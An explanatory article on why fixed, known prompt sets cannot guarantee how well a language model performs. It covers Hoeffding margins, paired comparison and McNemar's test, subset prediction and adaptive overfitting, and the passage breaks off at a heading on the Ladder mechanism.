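# Fixed prompt sets for comparing language models: why they give no guarantee against cherry-picking, and how sample size limits detection

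## What a fixed prompt set measures and what a guarantee requires

A language model produces text in reply to a prompt. Researchers and companies usually compare models by giving them all the same prompts and counting the correct answers. If one model scores 73% and another scores 70% on the same 1,000 prompts, most readers of the published results will conclude that the first is better. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on where the prompts came from and who had seen them beforehand.

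A fixed prompt set is a list of prompts chosen before the test and kept the same for every model. Adding a scoring rule makes it a benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, defines benchmarks as test datasets combined with performance metrics that represent some task or ability. A lot of money depends on the results. The review cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

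### Three questions for one table of scores

Deciding which of two models is better means comparing two uncertain scores, and a small gap between neighbours in a ranking is often not enough to tell. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for this kind of analysis, re-analyses a public comparison of many models. A third of the gaps between adjacent ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

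A buyer or a regulator may instead ask whether a model meets a standard, say 70% correct. Only the model's score is then uncertain, because the threshold is chosen. Eriksson and colleagues expect this use of benchmarks to be significant under the European Union's AI Act, both for showing that high-risk systems meet its accuracy requirements and for identifying general-purpose models that carry systemic risk.

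A customer who pays for a named model through an intermediary may wonder whether the answers really come from that model. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether two services run the same model, because the question concerns the whole distribution of answers and the percentage correct is only one summary of it. Two unrelated models can each get 700 prompts right without getting the same 700 right. One model can also score differently on two runs, since a language model normally picks its words with some randomness. According to *evalci*, the gap between two runs of one model can exceed the reported gap between two different models.

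### The score on the list and the rate behind it

The first model's score of 730 out of these 1,000 prompts on this run is a fact, so it needs no margin of error and no assumption about who wrote the prompts. If only the prompts on the list matter, there is little left to infer. An example might be a school with a complete bank of exam questions that it intends to put to a tutoring program.

Usually, though, the prompts stand in for something larger, such as the coding problems that a firm's engineers will bring to the model next year. The population of prompts about which someone wants a conclusion, with the probability of each, is the prompt distribution. Nobody observes a model's success rate over it. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives the formula for this rate as

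θ = E[ℓ(X, Y*, Y)],

where X is a random prompt from the distribution, Y* the reference answer, Y the model's answer and ℓ the score. If ℓ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, θ is the probability that the model answers a random prompt correctly.

In *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the listed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. NIST analyzed results for 22 models on three benchmarks. Its plots for one of these, GPQA-Diamond, show wider margins of error for generalized accuracy, because those margins must account for which questions happened to be on the list. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A provider can then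 truthfully report a win on the list that gives little information to a buyer with other prompts in mind.

The choice between the two targets depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats the listed problems as the right target when the benchmark itself is of interest, as when comparing two models on the same problems. A repeat of the evaluation would use those problems again, so their differences in difficulty do not count as sampling noise. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) also target a fixed list, to reduce the number of queries. They ask a model only some of a benchmark's questions and infer its accuracy on all of them, with up to five times fewer queries than uniform sampling would need for the same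 precision. The result applies only to the questions in that benchmark.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looks past the list and supposes that its questions are random draws from an unseen "super-population". The score on question i is then sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's average score on that question and εᵢ is the luck of one particular answer. The variance of the overall score splits accordingly:

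Var(average score) = (Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]) / n,

with σᵢ² for the variance of the luck on question i. Putting every question to the model many times shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone. In Miller's worked example, with right-or-wrong scoring and difficulty spread evenly between 0 and 1, the terms are 1/12 and 1/6, so repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance. The last third comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions will reduce it. For someone who cares about the list alone, that last third does not exist.

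### False alarms, missed differences and margins of error

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim being tested, which is usually that there is no difference. When comparing two models, the null hypothesis is that both have the same rate over the prompt distribution. When checking a model against a standard, it is that the model's rate does not exceed the threshold. When checking whether two services run the same model, it is that they do.

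The false positive rate is the probability that a test reports a difference when there is none. Testers commonly accept 5%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the tester sets this cut-off when designing the study and does not change it in light of the data. Detection power is the probability that a test reports a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. The size must be stated because a test with ample power to detect a gap of twenty points may have very little power to detect a gap of one. If two models have true rates of 73% and 70%, and each answers its own random sample of 1,000 prompts, a conventional test at the 5% level will report the difference only about one time in three. Failing to find a difference with such a test is therefore weak evidence that the models are equal. Greenland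 and colleagues note more generally that an unremarkable result often shows only that the data cannot discriminate among competing hypotheses.

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of many valid applications. The percentage describes the procedure, not the probability that one particular interval, already computed, contains the true value. Even experts get this wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians, and found persistent misreadings in every group.

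### Hoeffding's inequality

The simplest guarantee for a percentage is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. In the general form that Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, sets out, it concerns independent random variables X₁, …, Xₙ, each lying between limits aᵢ and bᵢ, with sum Sₙ:

P(|Sₙ − E[Sₙ]| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

To apply it to a benchmark, score each prompt 1 or 0. Every bᵢ − aᵢ is then 1 and the sum in the denominator is n. Writing t as nε turns the statement about totals into one about rates:

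P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05. With n = 1,000, this gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points. The first model's true rate therefore lies between 68.7% and 77.3%, and the second's between 65.7% and 74.3%, each with 95% confidence. The ranges overlap by more than five points, so they don't establish that the first model is better.

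Hoeffding's margin is cautious because it holds for every sample size and every true rate. Miller instead uses the standard error, a measure of typical chance variation, and an approximation that is good for large samples. For a score of 73% on 1,000 prompts, the standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that on either side, from 70.2% to 75.8%. The first model therefore narrowly clears a standard of 70%. But its three-point lead over a rival that scored 70% is not enough to show that it is better, at least if the two scores come from separate samples, because the rival's score is also uncertain and the margin on the difference grows to about 4.0 points. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt can narrow that margin.

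A single sample of prompts can also serve many models. In the machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) note that for k models and n prompts, the worst error grows only in proportion to √(log k / n). With 1,000 prompts, going from one model to 100 raises the margin that covers them all only from 4.3 points to about 6.4. This margin holds only if all 100 models were final before anyone drew the prompts.

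### The two conditions

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee regardless of how a model works or what its makers intended, provided the choice of prompts and model meets two conditions.

A guarantee requires the prompts to be independent random draws from the distribution of interest, but benchmarks are seldom built this way. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, argue that the distribution of interest depends on the use, so no single set of prompts can represent every user's. They reweighted the prompts in four well-known benchmarks to simulate other distributions, which shifted scores by as much as 10% and moved models by as many as five places in a ranking of up to 14.

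Prompts are also often not independent of one another. Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will tend to get several of them wrong. For one such benchmark, DROP, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error three times as large as when the questions were treated as independent. Several thousand grouped questions may then give an estimate only as precise as several hundred independent ones would.

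The other condition is that the model's builders finalized it without knowing the prompts. In Hoeffding's argument, the model is fixed and the prompts are random, so each prompt has the same probability θ of being one the model gets right. If a provider has adjusted the model based on the listed prompts, the probability of success on those prompts is no longer θ, and the inequality does not apply. In Hardt and Recht's terms, the sample must be fresh with respect to the models under test. They add that it is rarely practical to collect new data for every model, so the field reuses its test sets.

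### Two senses of "fixed"

A "fixed" prompt set can mean one whose prompts are settled and known, or one whose size, say 1,000 prompts, the tester chose before starting. Published benchmarks are normally fixed in both senses, and people easily confuse the two.

An auditor can fix the number of prompts in advance, as the calculation above requires, as long as the provider finalizes the model without knowing the prompts themselves. A fresh draw, meaning a random sample that the auditor takes after the model is final and that the provider has not seen, can therefore have a fixed size. A tester who instead draws fresh random prompts one at a time, checks the gap after each, and stops as soon as it seems convincing will report false differences more than 5% of the time, even though no provider saw the prompts. Testers who want to stop early need a sequential test, which accounts for the repeated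 checks.

### Who chooses, who sees and who reports

The provider builds or serves the model and gains from a good result. The auditor tests the model and wants an accurate result. There is often also a benchmark organiser, who writes or collects the prompts and may keep a public ranking.

When the provider chooses the prompts, runs the test and publishes the figure, readers have only the provider's word that both conditions hold. They also have to trust how the provider chose which results to report, which Greenland and colleagues count among the assumptions behind every interval and every test. If a provider runs several tests and publishes only the most flattering result, intervals selected this way can't be expected to contain the true value 95% of the time.

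When an organiser publishes a list of prompts, providers can no longer choose the prompts themselves, but they can all read the list, so their models may no longer be independent of it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that public test questions can enter training data, by accident or by design, and that benchmark creators may collude with model companies.

An organiser's choice of prompts can bias a comparison even when it is made in good faith. For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, the organisers admitted a problem only if five particular models had failed it on a single attempt. *Benchmarking is Broken* points out that new models which differ from those five will look better as a result. Because the organisers fitted the prompts to certain models, the prompts are not independent of the models, even though nobody tuned a model to them, and they are not a random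 sample of hard problems.

Some organisers keep their prompts secret. Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, uses one hidden set for the public ranking during a contest and a second, unused until the end, to decide the winner. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a July 2026 trade-press report from PYMNTS, describes a similar government programme in which NIST tests models on data that their developers cannot see. Outside researchers may contribute the datasets, so whether the prompts resemble random draws from any particular population depends on those contributors.

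Keeping the prompts secret keeps the model independent of them for a while. *CapBencher*, a 2026 paper on benchmark design, observes that developers who submit models repeatedly and see the scores can still fit a test they have never read. This is presumably why a competition needs a second hidden set. Outsiders also cannot inspect a secret list, so they have to trust the organiser's choice of prompts. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) weigh this problem against the risk of models training on public tests.

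An auditor can ensure both conditions by drawing the prompts at random once the model is final and publishing every result. People may still dispute which prompt distribution the auditor should draw from. They may also dispute whether the guarantee applies to the model customers use, because a provider that serves its model over the internet may give customers a different model from the one the auditor tested.

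## The case for comparing models on the same fixed prompts

Drawing new prompts for every test takes time and money, so most people who compare language models reuse an existing list. When two models answer the same prompts, a tester can compare them prompt by prompt and detect smaller differences than with two separate samples of the same size. Reusing a list also lets other people repeat the test and check the result. A claim about only the listed prompts holds no matter how the organiser chose them.

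### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

In the earlier example, models A and B score 73% and 70% on the same 1,000 prompts. Suppose both models get the same 640 prompts right and the same 210 wrong. A alone gets another 90 right, and B alone gets the remaining 60 right. These 150 prompts, on which one model succeeds and the other fails, are called discordant prompts. A's three-point lead comes entirely from them, since 90 − 60 = 30 prompts out of 1,000.

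To find the margin of error on that lead, score each prompt +1 if only A gets it right, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. Write δ for the difference in accuracy and d for the share of discordant prompts. The average of these scores is δ. Their squares are 1 on every discordant prompt and 0 elsewhere, so the average square is d. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, here d − δ², and averaging over n independent prompts divides it by n:

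Var(A's lead) = (d − δ²) / n.

With d = 0.15, δ = 0.03 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.1491 / 1,000), or about 1.2 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points, which excludes zero. With a separate sample of 1,000 prompts for each model, the standard error would be about 2.0 points, and the same lead would not be significant.

Pairing helps when the two models tend to do badly on the same questions. In Miller's notation, it lowers the variance of the estimated difference between their scores by 2·Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x is a model's average score on a question and n is the number of questions. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra queries. If both models' averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and chance plays no part in the answers, pairing cuts the variance by a third.

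Readers can't calculate the gain from the two percentages alone. If A had got 165 prompts right that B missed, and B had got 135 right that A missed, the scores would still be 73% and 70%, but the standard error would be 1.7 points and the interval would include zero. Miller therefore recommends that anyone reporting scores for two or more models also publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the scores.

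### McNemar's test

The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every prompt on which the models agree, because those prompts carry no information about which model is better. Let b be the number of prompts that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second does. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common version of the test statistic:

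χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

For counts of 90 and 60, the test statistic is 29²/150, or 5.6, which exceeds 3.84, the cut-off for a 5% false positive rate. For 165 and 135, it is 2.8, which is below the cut-off.

An exact version of the test needs no large-sample approximation. If two models are equally accurate, each discordant prompt is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 90 to 60, in either direction, occurs in about 2% of runs of 150 tosses. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which presents a Yiddish language model, uses the exact test to compare that model with a Llama model.

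In practice, the test often can't distinguish models that rank next to each other. *DRBENCHER* (2026) gave several models 268 questions that required looking up facts and calculating with them. Claude Opus 4.6 got 20.1% right and Gemini Flash 18.4%. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would arise about 24% of the time, so the lead is not significant. Opus's lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, was significant.

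How much pairing helps depends on how much individual answers vary by chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as one model's own standard error. The example above roughly fits, with a paired standard error of 1.2 points and a single-model standard error of 1.4. By this rule, pairing alone reduces the standard error about as much as doubling the number of prompts. Running each prompt many times as well reduces it much further, because pairing removes the difficulty that the models share, and most of the remaining variation is chance, which repetition averages out. For two typical models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that a lead must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 points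 with it, and only 2 to 4 points with both pairing and repetition.

### A shared list that others can check

Hardt and Recht trace shared test data to a scanner that Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky designed at Bell Labs in 1959 and used to record 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers. They then analysed Woody Bledsoe's character-recognition method and reported that they could not reproduce its results. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the punch cards. Bledsoe developed his method further on characters from 40 of the writers, tested it on those from the other ten, and got an error rate of about 60%. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, used the same split and got 41.7%. The two error rates were directly comparable because both men had tested on the same characters.

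Comparisons of language models are easiest to check when testers publish the result on every prompt, not only the total. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* comes with its test items, code and the raw scores of 19 models, so a reader can recompute every table without running a model. Wang's study was possible only because other researchers had released results of this kind. Stored results also save money, because a tester who keeps the old answers has to run only the new model, whereas a new set of prompts would require running every model again.

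However, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, Miller complains that evaluations often treat language models as deterministic. He advises against reducing this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, partly because doing so changes the behaviour under test. In one of his examples, with true-or-false questions, removing the randomness triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In another, it raises the model's expected score from 67% to 75%.

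Fixed prompts suit a developer who wants to know whether this week's version of a model is better than last week's. Such regression tests can be frequent, and Hardt and Recht report that speech-recognition researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour. The developer gains nothing from a flattering result. If A is the new version and B the old one, the 60 prompts that only B gets right also show what may have broken. Pairing works especially well here because the same prompts tend to be hard for both versions. Wang gives the example of two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on 500 software tasks. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish the two runs. Pairing alone put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the conventional 1.96, and averaging over five successive versions from each run raised it to 3.5. However,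 even an honest developer who tests on the same prompts often enough can gradually fit the model to them.

Some defenders of benchmarks care more about how models rank than about their scores. In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that accuracies change from one dataset to the next, even between similar ones, but rankings mostly carry over. In his best example, researchers built an image recognition dataset called ImageNot to differ as much as possible from the well-known benchmark ImageNet in everything but size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

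Hardt extends this to language models only with reservations. These models train on huge collections of web text, so a worse model may score higher because it has had more practice at the test task. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a weak model can change the order at the top. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that language-model benchmarks contradict one another even when they aim to test similar skills. They propose giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. That compares what the models could learn to do, but a customer who uses them as sold may want to know what they can already do.

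### Claims about the listed prompts alone

A claim about just the listed prompts does not require assuming that they were sampled from a larger set. Its margin of error only has to cover random variation in the answers, which the tester can measure by repeating the test. Wang accepts this margin when the particular questions are what matter, as in a driving test with published questions or a set of important unsolved problems. A firm is in a similar position when it checks a new model on the exact requests its last model got wrong. For most benchmarks, Wang thinks this margin is too narrow because people want to know about the ability behind the answers. Wang thinks the developers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, mistakenly used this narrow margin.

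### Whether benchmark questions count as a random sample

Treating benchmark questions as random draws, as Miller does, can change the conclusion of a comparison. In his hypothetical example, one model leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark but trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in several languages. With paired error bars, only the lead in mathematics is statistically significant, though a casual reader would prefer the other model because it scores higher on two of the three benchmarks.

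The MGSM result depends on a correction for related questions. That benchmark has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages each. Miller treats each problem as a cluster and computes

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the ordinary standard error stands. If they always agree, each cluster counts as a single observation. On real results from Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error for MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, it added only about 10%. The same correction works for paired differences.

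Clusters account for relations between prompts that the tester knows about. In 2024, Ailem and colleagues looked for hidden ones, using models that are now long outdated, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They ran 8 to 14 models on four benchmarks, each with about 1,000 to 1,200 prompts, and recorded each model's score on every prompt. They then shuffled each model's scores among the prompts, which preserves its total but destroys any pattern across models. On three of the four benchmarks, the real scores formed much clearer groups than the shuffled ones.

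This result is consistent with the prompts being independent draws. If some prompts are harder than others for every model, an independent random sample will contain the same kind of pattern, and shuffling will destroy it. Shared difficulty is also why paired comparison works. Ailem and colleagues got ten-point shifts by reweighting prompts, but they tried 100,000 sets of random weights. With 1,200 independent prompts and a score near 50%, such weights typically move the score by about 1.4 points, and over that many trials the highest and lowest results would differ by ten points or more by chance. Their more basic objection still holds, because the right weights depend on the user. An error bar reflects how much the score might have changed if the organiser had drawn other questions from the same source. It does not account for the difference between that source and the prompts a particular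 user will send, and drawing more questions from the same source will not reduce that difference.

Later work tries to correct for hidden relations between prompts. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of each question. In this theory, each new question adds its full share of information only if general ability alone explains why results on different questions are correlated. Real benchmark results don't meet that condition, so the post discounts the information from additional questions by a "deflation factor".

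Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this approximation for thousands of prompts but argue that it understates the uncertainty with fewer than a few hundred. In the extreme case, a model that gets all 30 prompts right has an estimated standard error of zero, even though it could fail on other prompts. The exact version of McNemar's test avoids the approximation for paired results.

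### Small subsets that predict a full score

Even a reusable list can be expensive to run. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of more than $10,000 to test one model on HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks. The paper shows that a model's results on about 100 well-chosen prompts can often predict its score on a full list of thousands.

To choose the prompts, they used public records of which questions earlier models had got right. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, they had records for 395 models. They used three quarters of the models to choose the prompts and the rest to test the predictions. From the records they fitted an item response model, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

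P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·θ + β)).

Here θ is a list of numbers for the model's abilities, α describes which abilities the question requires, and β reflects its difficulty. An algorithm sorts the questions into 100 groups with similar values of α and β and picks the question nearest the centre of each group. A new model answers only these 100 questions, and its score weights each answer by the size of its group. The method also estimates the new model's θ from its answers, uses it to predict how the model would do on the remaining questions, and combines the resulting estimate with the weighted score.

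On MMLU, the prediction was off by about 2 points on average and by at most 4 points for almost every model. For a model that scores 65%, a simple random sample of 100 questions would be off by nearly 4 points on average.

This accuracy depends on the new model resembling the old ones. Suppose a group contains 3% of the questions on MMLU. Its one representative then stands for about 420 questions, because earlier models tended to do equally well on all of them. A new model that gets the representative right and the others wrong will score almost three points too high. Hoeffding's inequality does not limit such errors, because the 100 questions are not a random sample. Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance, and its accuracy fell only slightly. A simpler version, which grouped questions directly by which models had got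 them right, did noticeably worse. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail easy questions while answering hard ones, and after rapid gains in capability. They recommend periodically choosing new prompts with data from newer models.

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods of predicting full benchmark results from a few prompts, using 19 benchmarks. Most of the methods did worse than drawing a random sample of prompts and using a regression on earlier models' results to fill in the rest. All the methods lost accuracy when the new model was stronger than the models used to make the prediction. Prediction therefore works worst on new models of unknown ability, the ones people most want to test. Zhang and colleagues' own correction did consistently better than the plain average of a random sample,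 but usually not by much.

Research from 2026 has not removed this dependence. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which picks whole benchmarks instead of single prompts, reports lower accuracy on unfamiliar model families and leaves open how quickly a selection goes out of date. *cua-speedrun* (2026) chose 32 tasks from OSWorld, a test of how well AI agents operate a computer. The best method had an average error of 4.4 points, compared with 6 for random choice and about 8 for a method inspired by item response theory. These figures are rough because the methods had only nine models to learn from. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) gets competitive results from nearly random subsets, using records from just five models, as long as they are not all weak. But if many testers reuse one random subset, they risk sharing an unrepresentative one. *HoloCosm* (2026) repeated the random choice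 ten times on three benchmarks and found that some subsets represented the full list much better than others.

A tester can have both the savings and a guarantee by using earlier models' results only as a guide to which questions to ask. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build on the method of Wu, Nair and Candès. For each of the N questions on the list, the tester predicts the new model's chance of success, pᵢ. The tester then draws a question at random, with a known probability qᵢ for each, and records Z = 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. The estimate of the average score on the list is

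average of all predictions + (Z − pᵢ) / (N·qᵢ).

The second term cancels any errors in the predictions, on average over the random draw. Poor predictions can widen the interval but do not make it invalid, even for a model unlike any before it. In some of Hsu and Shekhar's experiments, the tester got better results by ignoring the predictions when choosing questions and giving every question the same chance of being chosen.

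## The case that prompts known in advance give no guarantee

The interval from Hsu and Shekhar's method covers only the model's average score on the listed prompts. It gives no guarantee about other prompts if the provider chose the list or knew it before finishing the model.

### Why the score sets no limit on behaviour elsewhere

Suppose a list of 1,000 prompts is public and a model gets 73% of them right. Let p be the probability that a random prompt from the distribution is on the list, s the model's success rate on listed prompts and r its success rate on all others. Its true rate is then

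θ = p·s + (1 − p)·r.

The test measures s, which is 73% if all the listed prompts are equally likely to come up. For a model that handles open-ended requests, p is tiny, perhaps one in a million. The true rate is then almost exactly r, which nobody has measured.

If the prompts are drawn at random after the model is final, the success rate on them, s, is unlikely to be far from the success rate on all other prompts, r. But s and r can take any values if the provider knew the prompts while building the model, because some possible model treats the listed prompts differently from the rest and produces exactly those rates. A score of 73% is therefore compatible with a true rate of 5% or 95%.

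A longer list hardly helps. With 100,000 prompts instead of 1,000, p might rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and r would still be unknown. The exception is a list that covers most of what people will ask, like the school's complete bank of exam questions. If p is 90% and s is 73%, the true rate must lie between 65.7% and 75.7%, whatever the provider knew or did. The range is narrow because the list covers so much, not because of sampling.

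Hoeffding's inequality implies that, for any given model, at most 5% of random 1,000-prompt lists will give a score more than 4.3 points from the true rate. This doesn't mean that any given list is accurate for 95% of models. Every list gives badly wrong scores for some models, and a provider who knows the list can end up with one of them.

The limited size of real models does not provide a useful guarantee for a fixed prompt set. Some bounds hold for every model of a limited complexity at once, even if the developer has seen the prompts, but Hardt and Recht see little use for them. The point of testing is to let people build models however they like, and anyone who already had a useful bound of this kind would hardly need a test. These bounds also require far too many prompts for language models. A small language model might have a billion parameters of 16 bits each, which allows 2 to the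 power of 16 billion different models. A margin of five points that covers all of them would take more than two trillion prompts. Someone would also have to draw the prompts at random, so the bound would not apply to a list that the provider had chosen.

This argument doesn't show that scores on known prompts are usually wrong. A reader may have reason to believe them, but that reason has to come from evidence other than the score itself, such as a provider's record or similar results on other tests.

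### Margins of error for a sample that nobody drew

A provider can still report a margin of error with such a score. The formula uses only the score and the number of prompts, so a score of 73% on 1,000 prompts has a margin of 2.8 points either way, no matter who picked the prompts or who had seen them.

The 95% confidence level describes what would happen if many fresh lists of prompts were put to the same finished model. The published margin does not apply to a list the provider knew beforehand, because the provider might have built a different model for a different list.

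Making a known list longer makes this worse, because the reported margin of error shrinks while the true rate remains just as uncertain. At 100,000 prompts the margin is less than 0.3 points.

### Two examples of choosing prompts

A provider can also mislead readers by choosing which results to show, even if the model is independent of the prompts. For example, suppose a finished model has a true accuracy of 70%, and the provider has 5,000 prompts drawn at random. The provider splits them into ten non-overlapping subsets of 500, runs the model on all ten and publishes only the best score. The standard error for one subset is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the published score will average about 73.2%, which is about 3 points above the true accuracy purely by chance.

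The usual 95% interval lies entirely above the true 70% about 3% of the time for a single subset and about 24% of the time for the best of ten. The gain from picking the best subset is larger when subsets are smaller, about 10 points for the best of ten subsets of 50 prompts. It grows only slowly with the number of subsets, to about 5 points for the best of a hundred subsets of 500.

The same choice can make one of two equally accurate models appear better. Suppose that on 15% of prompts, one model is right and the other is wrong. On the subset that most favours the provider's model, that model will lead by an average of about 2.7 points. Publishing all ten results would remove the problem, since their average is an ordinary score on 5,000 prompts, with a margin of about 1.3 points.

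Choosing individual prompts after seeing the answers can distort the comparison far more. In the earlier comparison, model A scored 73% and model B 70% on the same 1,000 prompts, with 90 prompts that only A got right and 60 that only B did. A provider who publishes only those 90 prompts can report 100% for A and 0% for B. Publishing only the other 60 reverses the scores, although B is the weaker model on the full list. Every answer in both reports is genuine, and anyone who repeats the test on the published prompts will get much the same result.

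The provider only needs enough prompts of the right kind. At the same rates, finding 500 prompts that A gets right and B gets wrong means trying about 5,600 prompts, and finding 500 with the reverse result means trying about 8,300. McNemar's test is not valid for either list, because it assumes that equally good models are equally likely to win each discordant prompt, and the provider has discarded every prompt that the other model won. If applied anyway, the test would count a 500-to-0 split as overwhelming evidence, since two equally good models would produce such a split less than once in 10^150 tries.

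A close result can change with much less selection. If someone removes 60 of the 90 prompts that only A got right, A is left with 670 correct answers out of 940 and B with 700, so B leads by about 3 points. This could happen unintentionally if B's developers look for faulty questions only among the ones that B got wrong.

### When the provider has only a few options

Some of the guarantee survives if the provider must choose from a short list of options that was complete before anyone saw the prompts or the answers. An option might be a model, a subset of the prompts or a pairing of the two, so five versions of a model and ten subsets make 50 options. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large error for each option. Adding up these probabilities over k options gives a limit on the chance that any of them is off by ε or more, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write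 as 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to α, the error probability that the auditor will accept, and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/α) / 2n),

where n is the number of prompts behind each score.

At α = 5%, the margin is 6.1 points for one subset of 500 prompts and 7.7 points for ten such subsets. The provider can look at all ten results and publish the best, and the 7.7-point margin will still be valid because it covers all ten scores at once.

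However, k has to include every option the provider might have reported, even the ones it never mentions. A reader who sees one score usually cannot find out how many others there were. If the provider may pick any 500 of the 5,000 prompts, the number of options has more than 700 digits. The formula then gives a margin of more than 100 points, which sets no limit. The example with scores of 100% and 0% shows that this is not just a weakness of the formula.

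### When each new model depends on earlier scores

Developers usually test one model, look at the score, change something and test again, rather than testing a fixed list of models all at once. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes data analysis in general this way, with analysts basing new hypotheses on earlier results and many people sharing and reusing the same datasets. Statisticians call choices that depend on earlier results adaptive. Hardt and Recht trace the warning about this practice to a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who called it "training on the testing data" and noted that it often goes unnoticed until new samples arrive.

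Choosing submissions based on earlier scores can fit a model even to hidden prompts, because each score gives a little information about the answers. Blum and Hardt prove that, in the worst case, k fully reported scores on n prompts can inflate the final result by an amount proportional to √(k/n). If the submissions are all listed beforehand, the error grows only in proportion to √(log k / n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first error by 10 and the second by only about 1.4.

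Blum and Hardt tried this on a simulated contest with 12,000 yes-or-no items, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The organiser reported every score correctly, but the final submission's public score looked clearly better than chance, while its score on the other 8,000 items was no better than chance.

Hardt and Recht also prove an upper limit on the damage from adaptive choices, by counting the models those choices could lead to. A score on n right-or-wrong prompts can take only n + 1 values. If a developer sees only the scores, and each new model depends only on the scores so far, then k rounds can lead to at most (n + 1)^k different models. This set of models depends on how the developer reacts to scores, not on which prompts the organiser draws, so the formula for listed options applies with (n + 1)^k in place of k. The margin then grows roughly as √(k·log n / n), close to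 the worst case that Blum and Hardt found.

In practice the damage is often smaller, and Hardt and Recht suggest two reasons. Models tend to make similar mistakes, so a long series of models explores fewer possibilities than the worst case allows. Researchers also tend to care only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and they ignore much of the other information in the scores. Both reasons depend on people trying to build good models, so they offer no protection against a provider who wants only a good score.

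### The Ladder mechanism

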